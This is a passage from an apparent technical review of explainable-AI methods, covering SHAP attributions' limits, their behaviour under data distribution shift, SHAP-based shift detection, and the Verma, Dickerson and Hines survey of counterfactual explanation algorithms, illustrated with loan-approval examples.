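The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution. For example, suppose income is the only feature, half of the background applicants earn £30,000, and the other half earn £60,000. We want to explain the score of 0.5 for someone on £30,000. If the model gives people on £60,000 a score of 0.3, the average is 0.4 and income gets an attribution of +0.1. The attribution is the same whether the score rises or falls between £25,000 and £35,000, because the calculation uses only the scores at £30,000 and £60,000. If the score at £60,000 were 0.7, the attribution would be −0.1, even with no change in how the model treats people near £30,000. Linearity extends the argument to models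 with more features.

Every income in this example is realistic, so restricting SHAP to the data manifold would not help. With only one feature, conditional SHAP gives the same answer as marginal SHAP, so it has this weakness too, although the theorem doesn't formally cover it. The problem comes from answering a question about small changes in income by comparing the applicant with people whose incomes are very different.

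A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They checked whether attributions predicted if raising the feature was better than lowering it, and if the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients, another complete and linear method, did little better than guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

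The test of direction assumed that a positive SHAP value means raising the feature would raise the output. This natural reading doesn't follow from SHAP's definition, under which a positive value means only that the feature's current value raises the output compared with the background. The results are evidence against reading SHAP values as directions, but they don't show that the values were wrong as averages.

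The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attributions. They still show how a linear model behaves, and the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no features like those in the loan example, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few values.

For other cases, they recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

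$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, a 5 percent change in one feature and an effect of 1 percent, five queries give a probability of about 92 percent. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and for ten features it is about 20,000. But many practical questions are narrower than this. If an applicant asks whether another £5,000 of income would have been enough, the bank can change that one number and run the model once.

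## Experiments on SHAP when the data distribution changes

A bank's SHAP values can change from one year to the next even when the method is working properly. The bank may have updated the background data, which changes the baseline for every value. Or this year's applicants may differ from last year's, so that the model uses their features differently and the SHAP values correctly reflect this. The method has failed only if its explanations describe the model less accurately than before. Papers on explanations under distribution shift do not always separate these cases.

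### New background data, same model

Suppose the economy improves, and each feature in the loan example now equals 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The model has not changed, and the same applicant still has both a job and savings.

| Known features | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| job | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| savings | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The job now raises the output by 0.16 if we add it first and by 0.2 if we add it second, so its SHAP value falls from 0.375 to 0.18. The value for savings falls by the same amount. The two values now sum to 0.36 instead of 0.75 because approval has become more common, which brings the average output closer to this applicant's prediction of 1.

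For a refused applicant with a job but no savings, the SHAP value of savings instead grows in magnitude, from −0.375 to −0.72, because a refusal is now further from the average prediction.

New background data can reverse the ranking of the features. If 80 percent of applicants have a job and 50 percent have savings, an applicant with both gets a SHAP value of 0.15 for the job and 0.45 for savings. If 50 percent have a job and 80 percent have savings, the two SHAP values swap.

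### Which background to use after a shift

Both sets of values are correct, but they use different baselines. SHAP explains why an applicant's score differs from last year's average when it uses the old background, and from this year's average when it uses the new one.

A bank that wants to track changes over time needs a fixed background. Suppose it keeps the old one and explains everyone in the new population. Each type of applicant gets the same explanation as before, but more applicants now have both a job and savings, so the average SHAP value of each feature rises from 0 to 0.195. The two averages add up to the whole increase in the model's average output, from 0.25 to 0.64. If the bank updates the background instead, both averages return to zero, and a monthly chart of them would show no change.

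An old background gradually becomes a less relevant comparison for explaining individual decisions. It can also lead SHAP to create more unrealistic inputs, because the method then combines features of people from different years. A bank could reasonably keep a fixed background for monitoring and a current one for explanations, as long as it records which one it used.

Exact marginal SHAP values can't become less accurate after a shift, because the formula and the chosen background define them. Errors can enter through any part of the explainer trained on old data, such as a generative imputer, a surrogate or an amortised explainer. In the payslip example, suppose payslips matched jobs perfectly last year but now match only 90 percent of the time. The correct conditional values are now 0.30 for the job and 0.20 for payslips, but last year's imputer still gives 0.25 for each.

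### Masking the most important features

In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) compared SHAP with their own method, PRoFILE, on shifted data. PRoFILE trains a second network alongside the model to estimate the model's loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. To explain a prediction, it masks one feature at a time and ranks the features by how much the estimated loss rises.

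One experiment used artificial data with 10 to 50 normally distributed features. Thiagarajan and colleagues trained a model on the original data, then generated two shifted versions of the data. In one, they changed the correlation between features by up to 0.2 in either direction. In the other, they raised each feature's variance from 1 to between 1.25 and 1.75. They repeated this with 10 datasets of 5,000 examples.

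Each explanation was scored by setting its top-ranked quarter of the features to zero and measuring how far the log-odds of the model's prediction fell, with a larger fall counting as better. If the predicted probability falls from 90 to 50 percent, for example, the score is ln 9, or about 2.2. PRoFILE scored well above SHAP and the other methods under both shifts.

Another experiment used an image classifier trained on clean photographs and compared explanations of its predictions for corrupted ones. Kernel SHAP was too slow for images, so the experiment used Deep SHAP instead. PRoFILE scored higher than the existing methods on every type of corruption except glass blur, where the scores were similar.

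These results don't show that the shift made SHAP worse. PRoFILE also beat the other methods on all six benchmarks without a shift, so SHAP's lower scores may not be due to the shift. The paper plots SHAP's scores without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how much they fell, if at all.

Even a clear fall in the score would be ambiguous, because the score also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a shift lowers the original probability from 90 to 70 percent, and masking the same features still brings it down to 50. The score drops from 2.2 to 0.85, although the explanation picked out the same features. This affects all the methods equally, since they explain the same predictions. But the test may favour PRoFILE, because it resembles PRoFILE's own procedure of masking features and checking whether the prediction gets worse, while SHAP averages over coalitions in which many other features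 may be missing too.

### Checking explanations against the model's predictions

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured more directly whether explanations match the model. It tested LIME and left SHAP for future work. The study measured the gap between two groups in fidelity, which is the share of people for whom LIME's linear model and the original model make the same prediction.

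Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two groups of about equal size. To create a covariate shift, they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data if one of their features was below a threshold. The test data still covered the whole population. At the strongest setting, the disadvantaged group's training data covered only 20 percent of the feature's range in that group's test data.

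They also simulated "concept shift", by which they mean a difference between groups, not a change between training and use. In the formula for the outcome, the feature's coefficient is 0.5 in the advantaged group. In the other group, it is 0.5 under "low" concept shift, −0.5 under "moderate" and −1.5 under "high". So the groups don't differ under "low" shift, while under "high" shift the feature has three times the effect in the opposite direction.

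The table shows the fidelity gap in percentage points, depending on whether the model could use group membership as a feature.

| Model | Full overlap | 20% overlap | Moderate concept shift | High concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with group | 0.18 | 4.46 | 1.47 | 5.92 |
| Neural network without group | 0.18 | 0.84 | 3.70 | 27.63 |
| Logistic regression with group | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
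| Logistic regression without group | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The gap of 27.63 points is large, but it provides little evidence about data that change over time, because the groups differed in the same way during training and testing. A likely cause is that a neural network can learn a sharply curved function to handle two groups with opposite patterns, and LIME's linear approximation can't match such a function. Logistic regression can't learn that curve, so LIME approximates it more closely.

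The covariate-shift results are more relevant, but they did not fully hold on real data. Mhasawade and colleagues used the Adult census dataset of 48,842 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because men's incomes were harder to predict, and they limited the men in the training data to those who worked fewer than a given number of hours per week.

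When the overlap in working hours fell from 100 to 20 percent, the gap grew for models that did not use gender, from 0.41 to 2.14 points for logistic regression and from 2.94 to 4.61 for the neural network. For models that did use gender, the gap shrank, from 0.53 to 0.46 for logistic regression and from 2.93 to 0.50 for the neural network. In the simulations, by contrast, the models that used group membership were affected most. A covariate shift can evidently change how well LIME matches a model, but these results don't support a general rule about whether the gap grows or shrinks.

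In the Adult dataset, working hours also relate to income differently for men and women. When the training data had equal numbers of men and women, the fidelity gap ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 points across the four models. Mhasawade and colleagues could not vary the difference in how hours relate to income, as they had in the simulations, so it is unknown how much of the gap it caused.

Repeating the study with SHAP would require a different measure of fidelity. SHAP values and the base value add up to the model's prediction by construction, so checking that sum would show perfect fidelity for both groups. A useful test would need to check something the formula does not guarantee, such as how well the explanation predicts the model's outputs for masked inputs.

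### When change counts as unreliability

The preprint by Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposes a score for how stable explanations are. It makes a small change to the input, the features, the model or the data, and measures the distance $\Delta$ between the old and new explanations. The score is

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

so an explanation that doesn't change gets a perfect 1. For a shift in the data distribution, $\Delta$ is the distance between the average explanations before and after.

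In the loan example with a fixed background, this version lowers SHAP's score even though the SHAP values correctly reflect that more applicants have both a job and savings. The average SHAP values move from (0, 0) to (0.195, 0.195), a straight-line distance of about 0.28, and the score falls to 0.78. If the bank updates the background, both averages are zero and the score is a perfect 1, even though the SHAP values of an applicant with both a job and savings have fallen by half.

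In their main experiments, Sengupta and colleagues tested other kinds of change by adding noise to inputs, adding redundant features, moving to the next time step and comparing successive versions of a model during training. The table shows the distances for Deep SHAP, along with those for random attributions at the next time step.

| Data | Noise | Redundant feature | Next time step | Next model version | Random attributions, next time step |
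|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity (EEG) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.012 | 0.84 | 0.004 |
| Human activity (sensors) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.011 | −0.29 | 0.002 |
| Norwegian electricity demand | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.006 |

The time-step results come closest to showing how SHAP behaves when the data changes. SHAP values changed much more for electricity demand than for the other datasets, but demand can change a lot from hour to hour, and an accurate explanation should reflect that.

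Random attributions appear more stable over time than SHAP on all three datasets, which suggests that this measure of stability is a poor guide to whether an explanation is trustworthy. The table also includes a negative distance, which is impossible under the definition. The paper describes SHAP's explanations of the EEG data as noisier over time than those of integrated gradients, but it reports a smaller distance for SHAP (0.012 compared with 0.024).

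Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer that always returns the same answer would get a perfect reliability score but be useless. They conclude that reliability, as they define it, is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. When the data changes, it does not seem necessary either, since a correct explanation sometimes has to change.

### Do explanations degrade?

To show that SHAP degrades under shift, an experiment must compare its explanations with a correct answer both before and after the shift. Thiagarajan and colleagues had no correct answer for their shifted data and used the effect of masking as a substitute. The stability scores compare one explanation with another, so they can detect a change but not an error. Mhasawade and colleagues could check explanations against the model's own predictions, but they tested LIME rather than SHAP. Those predictions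 also gave a correct answer only for the model's output, not for the importance of each feature.

A suitable experiment seems feasible because TreeSHAP can compute exact marginal SHAP values for tree ensembles. A researcher could train an amortised explainer on one year's data, apply it to later years, and measure its error against exact values computed with the same background data. If the error grew over time, the explainer would have degraded. A sampling method such as permutation sampling would be a useful control because it is not trained on old data, although its random error could also change if the new inputs made the model's outputs more variable.

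The current evidence shows that explanations change and that some methods do better than SHAP on masking tests. It does not establish whether SHAP describes models less accurately after a shift.

### Using the changes to detect a shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, put this sensitivity to use. A company often has to decide whether to trust a model on new data before it knows the true outcomes. They propose comparing the SHAP values of new inputs with those of old ones:

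1. Train the model, and set aside some data from the same population for validation.
2. Compute SHAP values for the validation data and for the new data.
3. Label each set of SHAP values "old" or "new", and train a second classifier to tell them apart.
4. Test this classifier on examples it has not seen. If it does no better than chance, there is no sign of a shift.
5. If it does better, look at which features' SHAP values it relies on.

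The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new example a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the loan example, with a fixed background and the increase from 0.5 to 0.8, the best possible classifier using the SHAP values has an AUC of 0.725. A classifier using only the model's predictions can reach at most 0.695, because applicants who lack one feature get the same prediction as those who lack both. The best classifier using the inputs also reaches 0.725, so the SHAP values have no advantage over the inputs in this example.

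Mougan and colleagues give examples where tests on SHAP values should detect relevant changes better than tests on the inputs or predictions. If a feature that the model ignores changes, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, but the model's behaviour and its SHAP values (at least the marginal ones) stay the same. In another example, a model adds two features. At first $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 1 to 2, and then they swap ranges. The distribution of the predictions doesn't change, but with a fixed background, the average SHAP value of $x_1$ rises by 1 and that of $x_2$ falls by 1.

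They also tested a change in correlation using 50,000 examples from each population. The model learned to predict the product of two normally distributed features, whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of a single variable in two samples, found no difference in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but it did find one in the SHAP values (p-values below $10^{-147}$).

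The predictions would have revealed the shift just as well as SHAP, because when a model multiplies two independent features with a mean of zero, each marginal SHAP value is exactly half the prediction. SHAP can help more if the model also adds an unrelated third feature, because it separates that feature's contribution from the product's, while the predictions combine the two.

In the linear model example, the effect of changing the correlation on the explanation depends on the value function. The example uses conditional SHAP values calculated with the new correlation, so the explanation changes partly because the reference distribution has changed. With marginal SHAP and a fixed background, each feature's SHAP values would have the same distribution as before.

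In an earlier version of the paper, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) say they used path-dependent TreeSHAP for tree models. This recursion matches neither the conditional nor the marginal definition. It may still be good enough for detection, which only requires values that change when the model's behaviour does, but engineers should be more careful when using the values to diagnose the cause.

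### Results against other detectors

In the main comparison on artificial data, the target was the product of two features plus a third, and the correlation between the first two increased from 0 to 1. A second test used US census income data, with a model trained only on data from white people and new data that contained a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The table shows how closely each detector's output followed the size of the shift, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

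| Data compared | Method | Correlation shift | New group, boosted trees | New group, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predictions | Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Predictions | classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Predictions | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Inputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
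| Inputs | classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Feature rankings | NDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, and NDCG compares two rankings. SHAP values were the only option that did very well in every column, but the Wasserstein distance between predictions came close and doesn't require explanations. On the new-group test, the best input test did about as well as SHAP, and the paper describes the difference as statistically insignificant.

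The measure would give a score close to 1 even to a detector whose output rose steadily from 0.500 to only 0.501, which nobody could use in practice. The SHAP-based classifier was a logistic regression, and if the input-based one was too, its score of 0.18 is unsurprising. A linear classifier can't detect a change in correlation when the average of each feature stays the same, but a more flexible one might have detected it.

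The detector's AUC also depends on the types of predictive model and detector used. For one new-group shift, Mougan and colleagues tried seven types of predictive model with six types of detector, and the AUC ranged from 0.52 to about 0.63. Some of this variation is appropriate, since a shift can affect one model and not another. Decision trees with only one or two levels, for example, were unaffected. But the variation means a company can't use the same AUC threshold for every model.

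The stronger argument for the method is that it can suggest what has changed. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. The 2018 data from California was the most like the original data and the data from Puerto Rico the least, with place of birth as the most important feature in the difference. In the earlier version of the paper, citizenship status mattered most in Puerto Rico for a model of commuting times. These are plausible leads for an engineer, but they don't show that the model's predictions were worse in Puerto Rico.

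### What the detector can't find

The detector can't find a pure concept shift, because the SHAP values stay the same, as in the earlier example of borrowers who start to default. Mougan and colleagues state this limit and add that their method can't predict how much a model's accuracy will fall. With labels for the new data, one can train a second model and compare its SHAP values with those of the original. In an artificial example, this comparison revealed a concept shift that didn't show up in the separate distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions. But a bank that has the labels can also measure its model's accuracy directly.

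The experiments used only tabular data, so it remains open whether the method works for images or text. The method also takes more computation than monitoring predictions, since every new input needs an explanation. The extra computation is small with TreeSHAP but could be substantial for a large neural network.

Other methods use Shapley values to divide a drop in performance, or a change in the average prediction, among its possible causes. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in the average prediction among changes in subgroups, such as the share of applicants who have a job. It assigns Shapley values to changes in the population rather than to the features of one applicant, so it doesn't test whether individual explanations remain accurate.

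### Deployed systems

The experiments above used artificial data or existing datasets, but companies can already monitor attributions in live systems. Mougan and colleagues cite Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor, a commercial tool that uses NDCG to compare how features rank by attribution in training data and new data. They also cite Lundberg and colleagues, who plotted SHAP values to find possible bugs in a data pipeline. These examples show that people consider the approach practical, but they don't establish that its alarms are usually right.

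Rankings in particular can stay the same when the data shifts. In the loan example, job and savings remain equally important when both become more common, so their ranking doesn't change even though the average output rises from 0.25 to 0.64. This may partly explain why NDCG did poorly in the comparison above.

Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), distinguishes monitoring before a model's predictions reach users from monitoring after the true outcomes arrive. A bank could connect the two in a field test by recording every alarm from a SHAP-based detector, waiting until it knows which borrowers repaid, and checking whether the alarms came before drops in accuracy. It would also need to run a simple test on the predictions, because existing results suggest that this might catch many of the same shifts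 with much less computation.

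## What the Verma, Dickerson and Hines survey found about counterfactual methods

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, and by the summer of 2020 researchers had published dozens of algorithms for finding them. Verma and colleagues judged these algorithms against a single list of properties, so readers can count how many rely on a generative model.

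Verma, Dickerson and Hines started from five papers that others had recommended and followed up the references. They also searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar for "counterfactual explanations", "recourse" and "inverse classification", another name for much the same task. They kept papers on classification from the previous five years, up to the end of July 2020.

Verma, Dickerson and Hines found 39 papers. They describe all 39 as proposing algorithms, but their main table has only 29 rows. The other ten papers mostly discuss related matters, such as the conflict between helpful explanations and privacy. One of the ten does propose a method, based on a type of variational autoencoder. The method learns from the training data without using the model being explained, so its suggestions may not produce the desired prediction.

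### What the survey asks of a counterfactual

Verma and colleagues start from the objective of Wachter and colleagues and add one requirement at a time, until they arrive at

$$\arg\min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x') + g(x'-x) + l(x';X)$$

The first two terms are the original ones, for validity and distance. The additions are:

- Actionability: the search considers only the set $\mathcal{A}$ of inputs that the person could reach. It can't change race or country of origin, for example. A credit score is an intermediate case, since it can change but only as a result of other changes, such as a higher income.
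- Sparsity: the term $g$ penalises changes to many features, because people find short explanations easier to understand.
- Closeness to the data manifold: the term $l$ penalises inputs unlike the training data $X$.

A drawing in the survey illustrates the last term. Two paths lead from a refused applicant across the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. The shorter path ends outside the region that contains the training data, while the longer one stays inside it. Both endpoints are valid counterfactuals, and without $l$ the search would choose the shorter path.

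In the payslip example, the model approves anyone with a job, and everyone in the data with a job also gets payslips. For an applicant with neither, (0,0), the nearest counterfactual is (1,0), a job without payslips. The realistic one is (1,1), which takes two changes. If $d$ and $g$ each count the changed features, together they give (1,0) a penalty of 2 and (1,1) a penalty of 4. The search chooses (1,1) only if $l$ adds more than 2 to the penalty for (1,0), a combination that never occurs in the data. The formula has no separate weights for these terms, so the result depends on how the analyst scales them.

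Sparsity and realism can therefore conflict. After finding a counterfactual, some algorithms make it sparser by restoring changed features to their original values, smallest change first, for as long as the desired prediction holds. In the payslip example, this procedure could start from the realistic (1,1), restore the payslips to 0, and end at the unrealistic (1,0).

Counterfactuals should also respect causality, though the formula has no term for it. Earning a degree takes time, so a counterfactual that adds a degree should also raise the applicant's age. Most algorithms that handle such relations need a complete causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which, and analysts rarely have one. A method by Mahajan and colleagues can work with a partial graph. It is also amortised, meaning that it trains a VAE once and can then produce counterfactuals for any number of people without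 a new search for each.

Of the 29 algorithms, 18 limited the number or total size of the changes, 11 kept counterfactuals close to the data, 10 considered which features a person could change, and 3 considered causal relations. None met all four requirements, and only a genetic algorithm by Dandl and colleagues met the first three.

### How the algorithms search

The survey's table also lists how much access to the model each algorithm needs. The breakdown below combines this with the descriptions in the text.

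| Search method | Algorithms | Access needed | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 9 | gradients | differentiable models, such as neural networks |
| Gradients or predictions | 2 | either | differentiable models |
| Mathematical solvers | 5 | the complete model | linear or piecewise linear models, and in one case tree ensembles |
| Search through decision trees | 3 | the complete model | tree ensembles |
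| Genetic algorithms | 3 | predictions | any |
| Other gradient-free optimisation | 2 | predictions | any |
| Heuristics | 4 | predictions | any |
| Path through existing data | 1 | predictions | any |

A gradient method changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the objective, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Verma and colleagues write that a majority of methods work this way, but at most 11 of the 29 methods in their table do. Categorical features such as marital status are hard for these methods to handle because a small step can end between two categories.

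A solver takes the model as a set of equations and inequalities and looks for the smallest change that satisfies them. Verma and colleagues say this approach offers guarantees and fast optimisation, although the hardness results for neural networks and tree ensembles mean it can't be fast on every large model.

Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate inputs, select those with the best scores, combine and alter them at random, and repeat. They require only the model's predictions and handle categories naturally. The heuristics vary more. One fits a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around the applicant and looks for the fewest conditions that would have to flip to change the prediction. Another changes a single feature, and a third uses SHAP values to construct the counterfactual.

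The access an algorithm needs determines who can use it. A bank has full access to its own model, so it can use any of these methods that suits that type of model. A consumer group that can only submit applications and read the decisions would be limited to the ten methods that work on any model using predictions alone and the two that can work without gradients on differentiable models.

### How many methods use a generative model

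A generative model is one way to keep counterfactuals realistic, but only five or possibly six of the 29 algorithms in the survey, about a fifth at most, relied on a VAE. Verma and colleagues mark 11 of the 29 as keeping close to the data manifold and describe five of these as using VAEs. Four train a VAE on the data, and the fifth samples from a VAE's codes and decodes the results. Another five use other means, and Verma and colleagues don't explain in the text how the remaining one stays close. They don't mention GANs in the main text.

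Among methods designed to produce realistic counterfactuals, the share was about half. The type of model also made a difference. All five VAE methods apply to differentiable models. A lender whose model is an ensemble of boosted trees would find four algorithms in the table that stay close to the data, none of which uses a VAE.

Two of the alternatives limit the distance between a counterfactual and its $k$ nearest neighbours in the training data. In the payslip example, (1,0) is one change away from every real applicant, so a limit of less than one change excludes it. The limit needs no training, but the analyst has to choose $k$, a distance function and a threshold. Keane and Smyth's method assembles counterfactuals from existing data points and treats a counterfactual as sparse only if it changes at most two features. Combining parts of real data points could still produce a person unlike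 anyone in the data. A fourth method maps its result back to the domain of the data.

FACE, by Poyiadzi and colleagues, avoids the problem by never creating a new input. It treats the training data as a network and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route from the refused applicant to an existing person with the desired prediction.

For example, suppose a refused applicant earns £20,000 and has £2,000 saved. One approved applicant earns £22,000 and has £14,000 saved, and another earns £35,000 and has £8,000 saved. The first is closer if we add up the differences in income and savings (£14,000 against £21,000). But suppose the data also include someone who earns £25,000 with £4,000 saved and someone who earns £30,000 with £6,000 saved. If the network links only people whose incomes differ by at most £5,000 and whose savings differ by at most £2,000, a chain of links leads to the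 second approved applicant but not the first, so the search returns the second.

The result is a real customer from the training data, so it is realistic as long as the data are up to date. However, the nearest reachable customer may be very different from the applicant, and the bank may reveal that customer's details if it passes them on unchanged.

These counts describe the algorithms researchers had designed and don't show which ones banks used or which worked. A "yes" for data manifold means only that an algorithm has some mechanism for staying close to the data. Verma and colleagues did not run the 29 algorithms on a common dataset, so readers can't use the table to rank them. The way they collected papers may also have affected the proportions. One of their five starting papers was the VAE method by Mahajan and colleagues, and following its references could have led them to more papers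 of the same kind. The survey is still good evidence against the claim that all counterfactual methods need a generator, because a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it.

### Adversarial examples and measures of realism

The other 18 algorithms have no mechanism for staying close to the data, so their objective is much like that of finding an adversarial example. Verma and colleagues argue that the two fields still have different goals. An adversarial change to an image is usually meant to be invisible and is often spread over many pixels, while a counterfactual should change a few features that the person can recognise. They add that researchers studying adversarial examples rarely consider the data manifold or whether anyone could make the change.

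Counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in purpose, but an algorithm designed to find useful counterfactuals can return an adversarial example instead. For instance, a model may approve an input only because it has overfitted its training data. Laugel and colleagues, in one of the ten papers outside the table, call such a counterfactual unjustified. They define a justified counterfactual as one that a continuous set of points connects to the training data.

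Researchers also measure how realistic a counterfactual is. Some compute its average distance to the nearest training points. Others use the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Others train a VAE on the data and test how well it reconstructs the counterfactual, since it should do badly on inputs unlike its training data.

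Verma and colleagues cite two papers that used the reconstruction measure, and both also used a VAE to generate their counterfactuals. This could make the results look better than they are, because if the VAE used for scoring has the same errors as the one used for generation, it will give flawed counterfactuals good scores.

One of these two papers, by Van Looveren and Klaise, proposed a measure that compares reconstructions by two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it. One has seen only examples of the desired class, the other only examples of the original class. The measure, IM1, is approximately

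$$\text{IM1} \approx \frac{\text{reconstruction error, desired class}}{\text{reconstruction error, original class}}$$

A lower IM1 is better. Suppose an attacker slightly alters an image of a 3 so that it still looks like a 3 but the classifier labels it an 8. The autoencoder for 3s should reconstruct the image well and the one for 8s should reconstruct it badly, so IM1 should be high. IM1 can therefore catch some adversarial examples that pass the validity test, provided the autoencoders are less vulnerable to such changes than the classifier.

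Some papers reported no measures like these and showed only a couple of inputs with their counterfactuals, which gives little idea of how often the method succeeds.

### Problems that were still open in 2020

Verma and colleagues end their survey with 15 research challenges. One is scalability, because 28 of the 29 algorithms had to solve a new optimisation problem for each person. Eight algorithms could return several counterfactuals for the same person, which gives that person a choice, but seven of the eight still needed a new run for the next person.

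Robustness is another challenge, because a counterfactual that depends on a quirk of one trained model may make no sense to the applicant. Verma and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from adversarial machine learning that certify that a prediction holds under small changes. Research on robustness has since grown, and a separate review, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), covers it.

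All the surveyed papers also assumed that the model would stay the same. Banks and credit card companies may update their models every 12 to 18 months, according to an industry source that Verma and colleagues cite. Someone who needs another £6,000 in savings and can put aside £200 a month will take 30 months, so the bank will probably have updated its model at least once by then. The papers also assumed that models are monotonic, so that, for example, a higher income never counts against an applicant.

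Even if the model doesn't change, a counterfactual can fail because it leaves out what must stay the same. In the survey's example, an applicant learns that a higher income would help and switches to a better-paid job. The switch resets their length of employment, which the model also uses, so they may end up worse off. Verma and colleagues propose an interactive service where people could check a plan before acting on it and get new advice if their circumstances change.

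In a 2021 follow-up, Verma and colleagues warn that the proposal may let anyone who can send a model many queries infer details of its training data. The follow-up also lists 12 obstacles to using counterfactuals in industry, where uptake had been slow. Several concern causality. Most datasets record people at one moment and don't follow how their features change, so they can't reveal a complete causal graph. The list draws partly on experience at a company that monitors machine-learning models, which gives it some practical weight, but it is not a survey of companies.

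Perhaps the most serious gap is that none of the 39 papers in the 2020 survey included a user study. Verma and colleagues call user studies the gold standard, because counterfactuals are supposed to help people act. The papers instead used substitutes such as distance and the number of changed features. Two earlier studies had found that participants preferred counterfactuals to explanations based on similar cases, but those studies compared kinds of explanation, not algorithms. The 39 papers therefore offered no direct evidence that people find a counterfactual near the data manifold easier to follow than one further away.

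Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues (2024) revised the review for *ACM Computing Surveys* as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*. The new title adds "algorithmic recourses". The first edition had already described the distinction between recourse and counterfactual explanations as blurred, because newer counterfactual methods also considered which changes a person could make. The proportions in the 2020 table may not hold for later methods. The 2020 survey closed only weeks after Ho and colleagues published their diffusion model, too early to cover counterfactual methods that build on it.

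### Different kinds of counterfactual

The survey took its list of properties from what researchers had proposed, so we can't tell from it whether the properties are compatible or whether the field has overlooked other kinds of counterfactual. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) instead start from nine axioms that a counterfactual explainer might satisfy, prove which combinations are possible, and find that these lead to five types of counterfactual.

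The table applies their definitions to the loan model that approves only applicants with both a job and savings. The applicant has a job but no savings, so the model refuses the loan.

| Type | What it identifies | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | values shared by everyone who gets this decision | none |
| Local necessary reason | the applicant's current values that would change the decision if they alone were different | no savings |
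| Global sufficient reason | values that rule out this decision for anyone | a job and savings |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | values new to the applicant that rule out this decision whatever the other features are | none |
| Credulous sufficient reason | values new to the applicant that change the decision if everything else stays the same | savings |

The last type is the familiar counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing explainers belong to it, and that those that search for the closest input differ only in how they rank candidates. Many of the differences in the 2020 survey, such as whether an algorithm limits the number of changes or their total size, are therefore within this one type.

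Their results also explain why the applicant who changed jobs for a higher income could be refused again. A credulous sufficient reason works only if the other features stay as they are. One of their impossibility theorems shows that no explainer can always return an answer while mentioning only values new to the applicant and guaranteeing a different decision whatever the other features are. Here, savings alone don't guarantee approval if the applicant might lose their job, so a guarantee has to mention the job they already have. A bank could give the global sufficient reason alongside the usual counterfactual, so that the applicant would know to keep the job while saving.

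Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons may suit people better than sufficient ones, because they are shorter and cover every alternative value at once. This suggestion relies on general findings that people like concise explanations. A reason such as "no savings" is concise, but for a feature with many values, such as income, a local necessary reason exists only if every other value would change the decision. If a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would also refuse them at £31,000, there is no local necessary reason based on income alone.

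None of the nine axioms requires a counterfactual to be realistic, and the definitions treat every combination of values as possible. In the payslip example, every real applicant with payslips gets a loan, but having payslips is not a global sufficient reason, because the model would refuse an applicant with payslips and no job, even though no such person exists. The axioms can be used to show what an explanation guarantees about the model, but the analyst chooses which inputs count as realistic, and may use a limit on distance, existing data points or a generative model to do so.

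## Experiments with counterfactuals made by generative models

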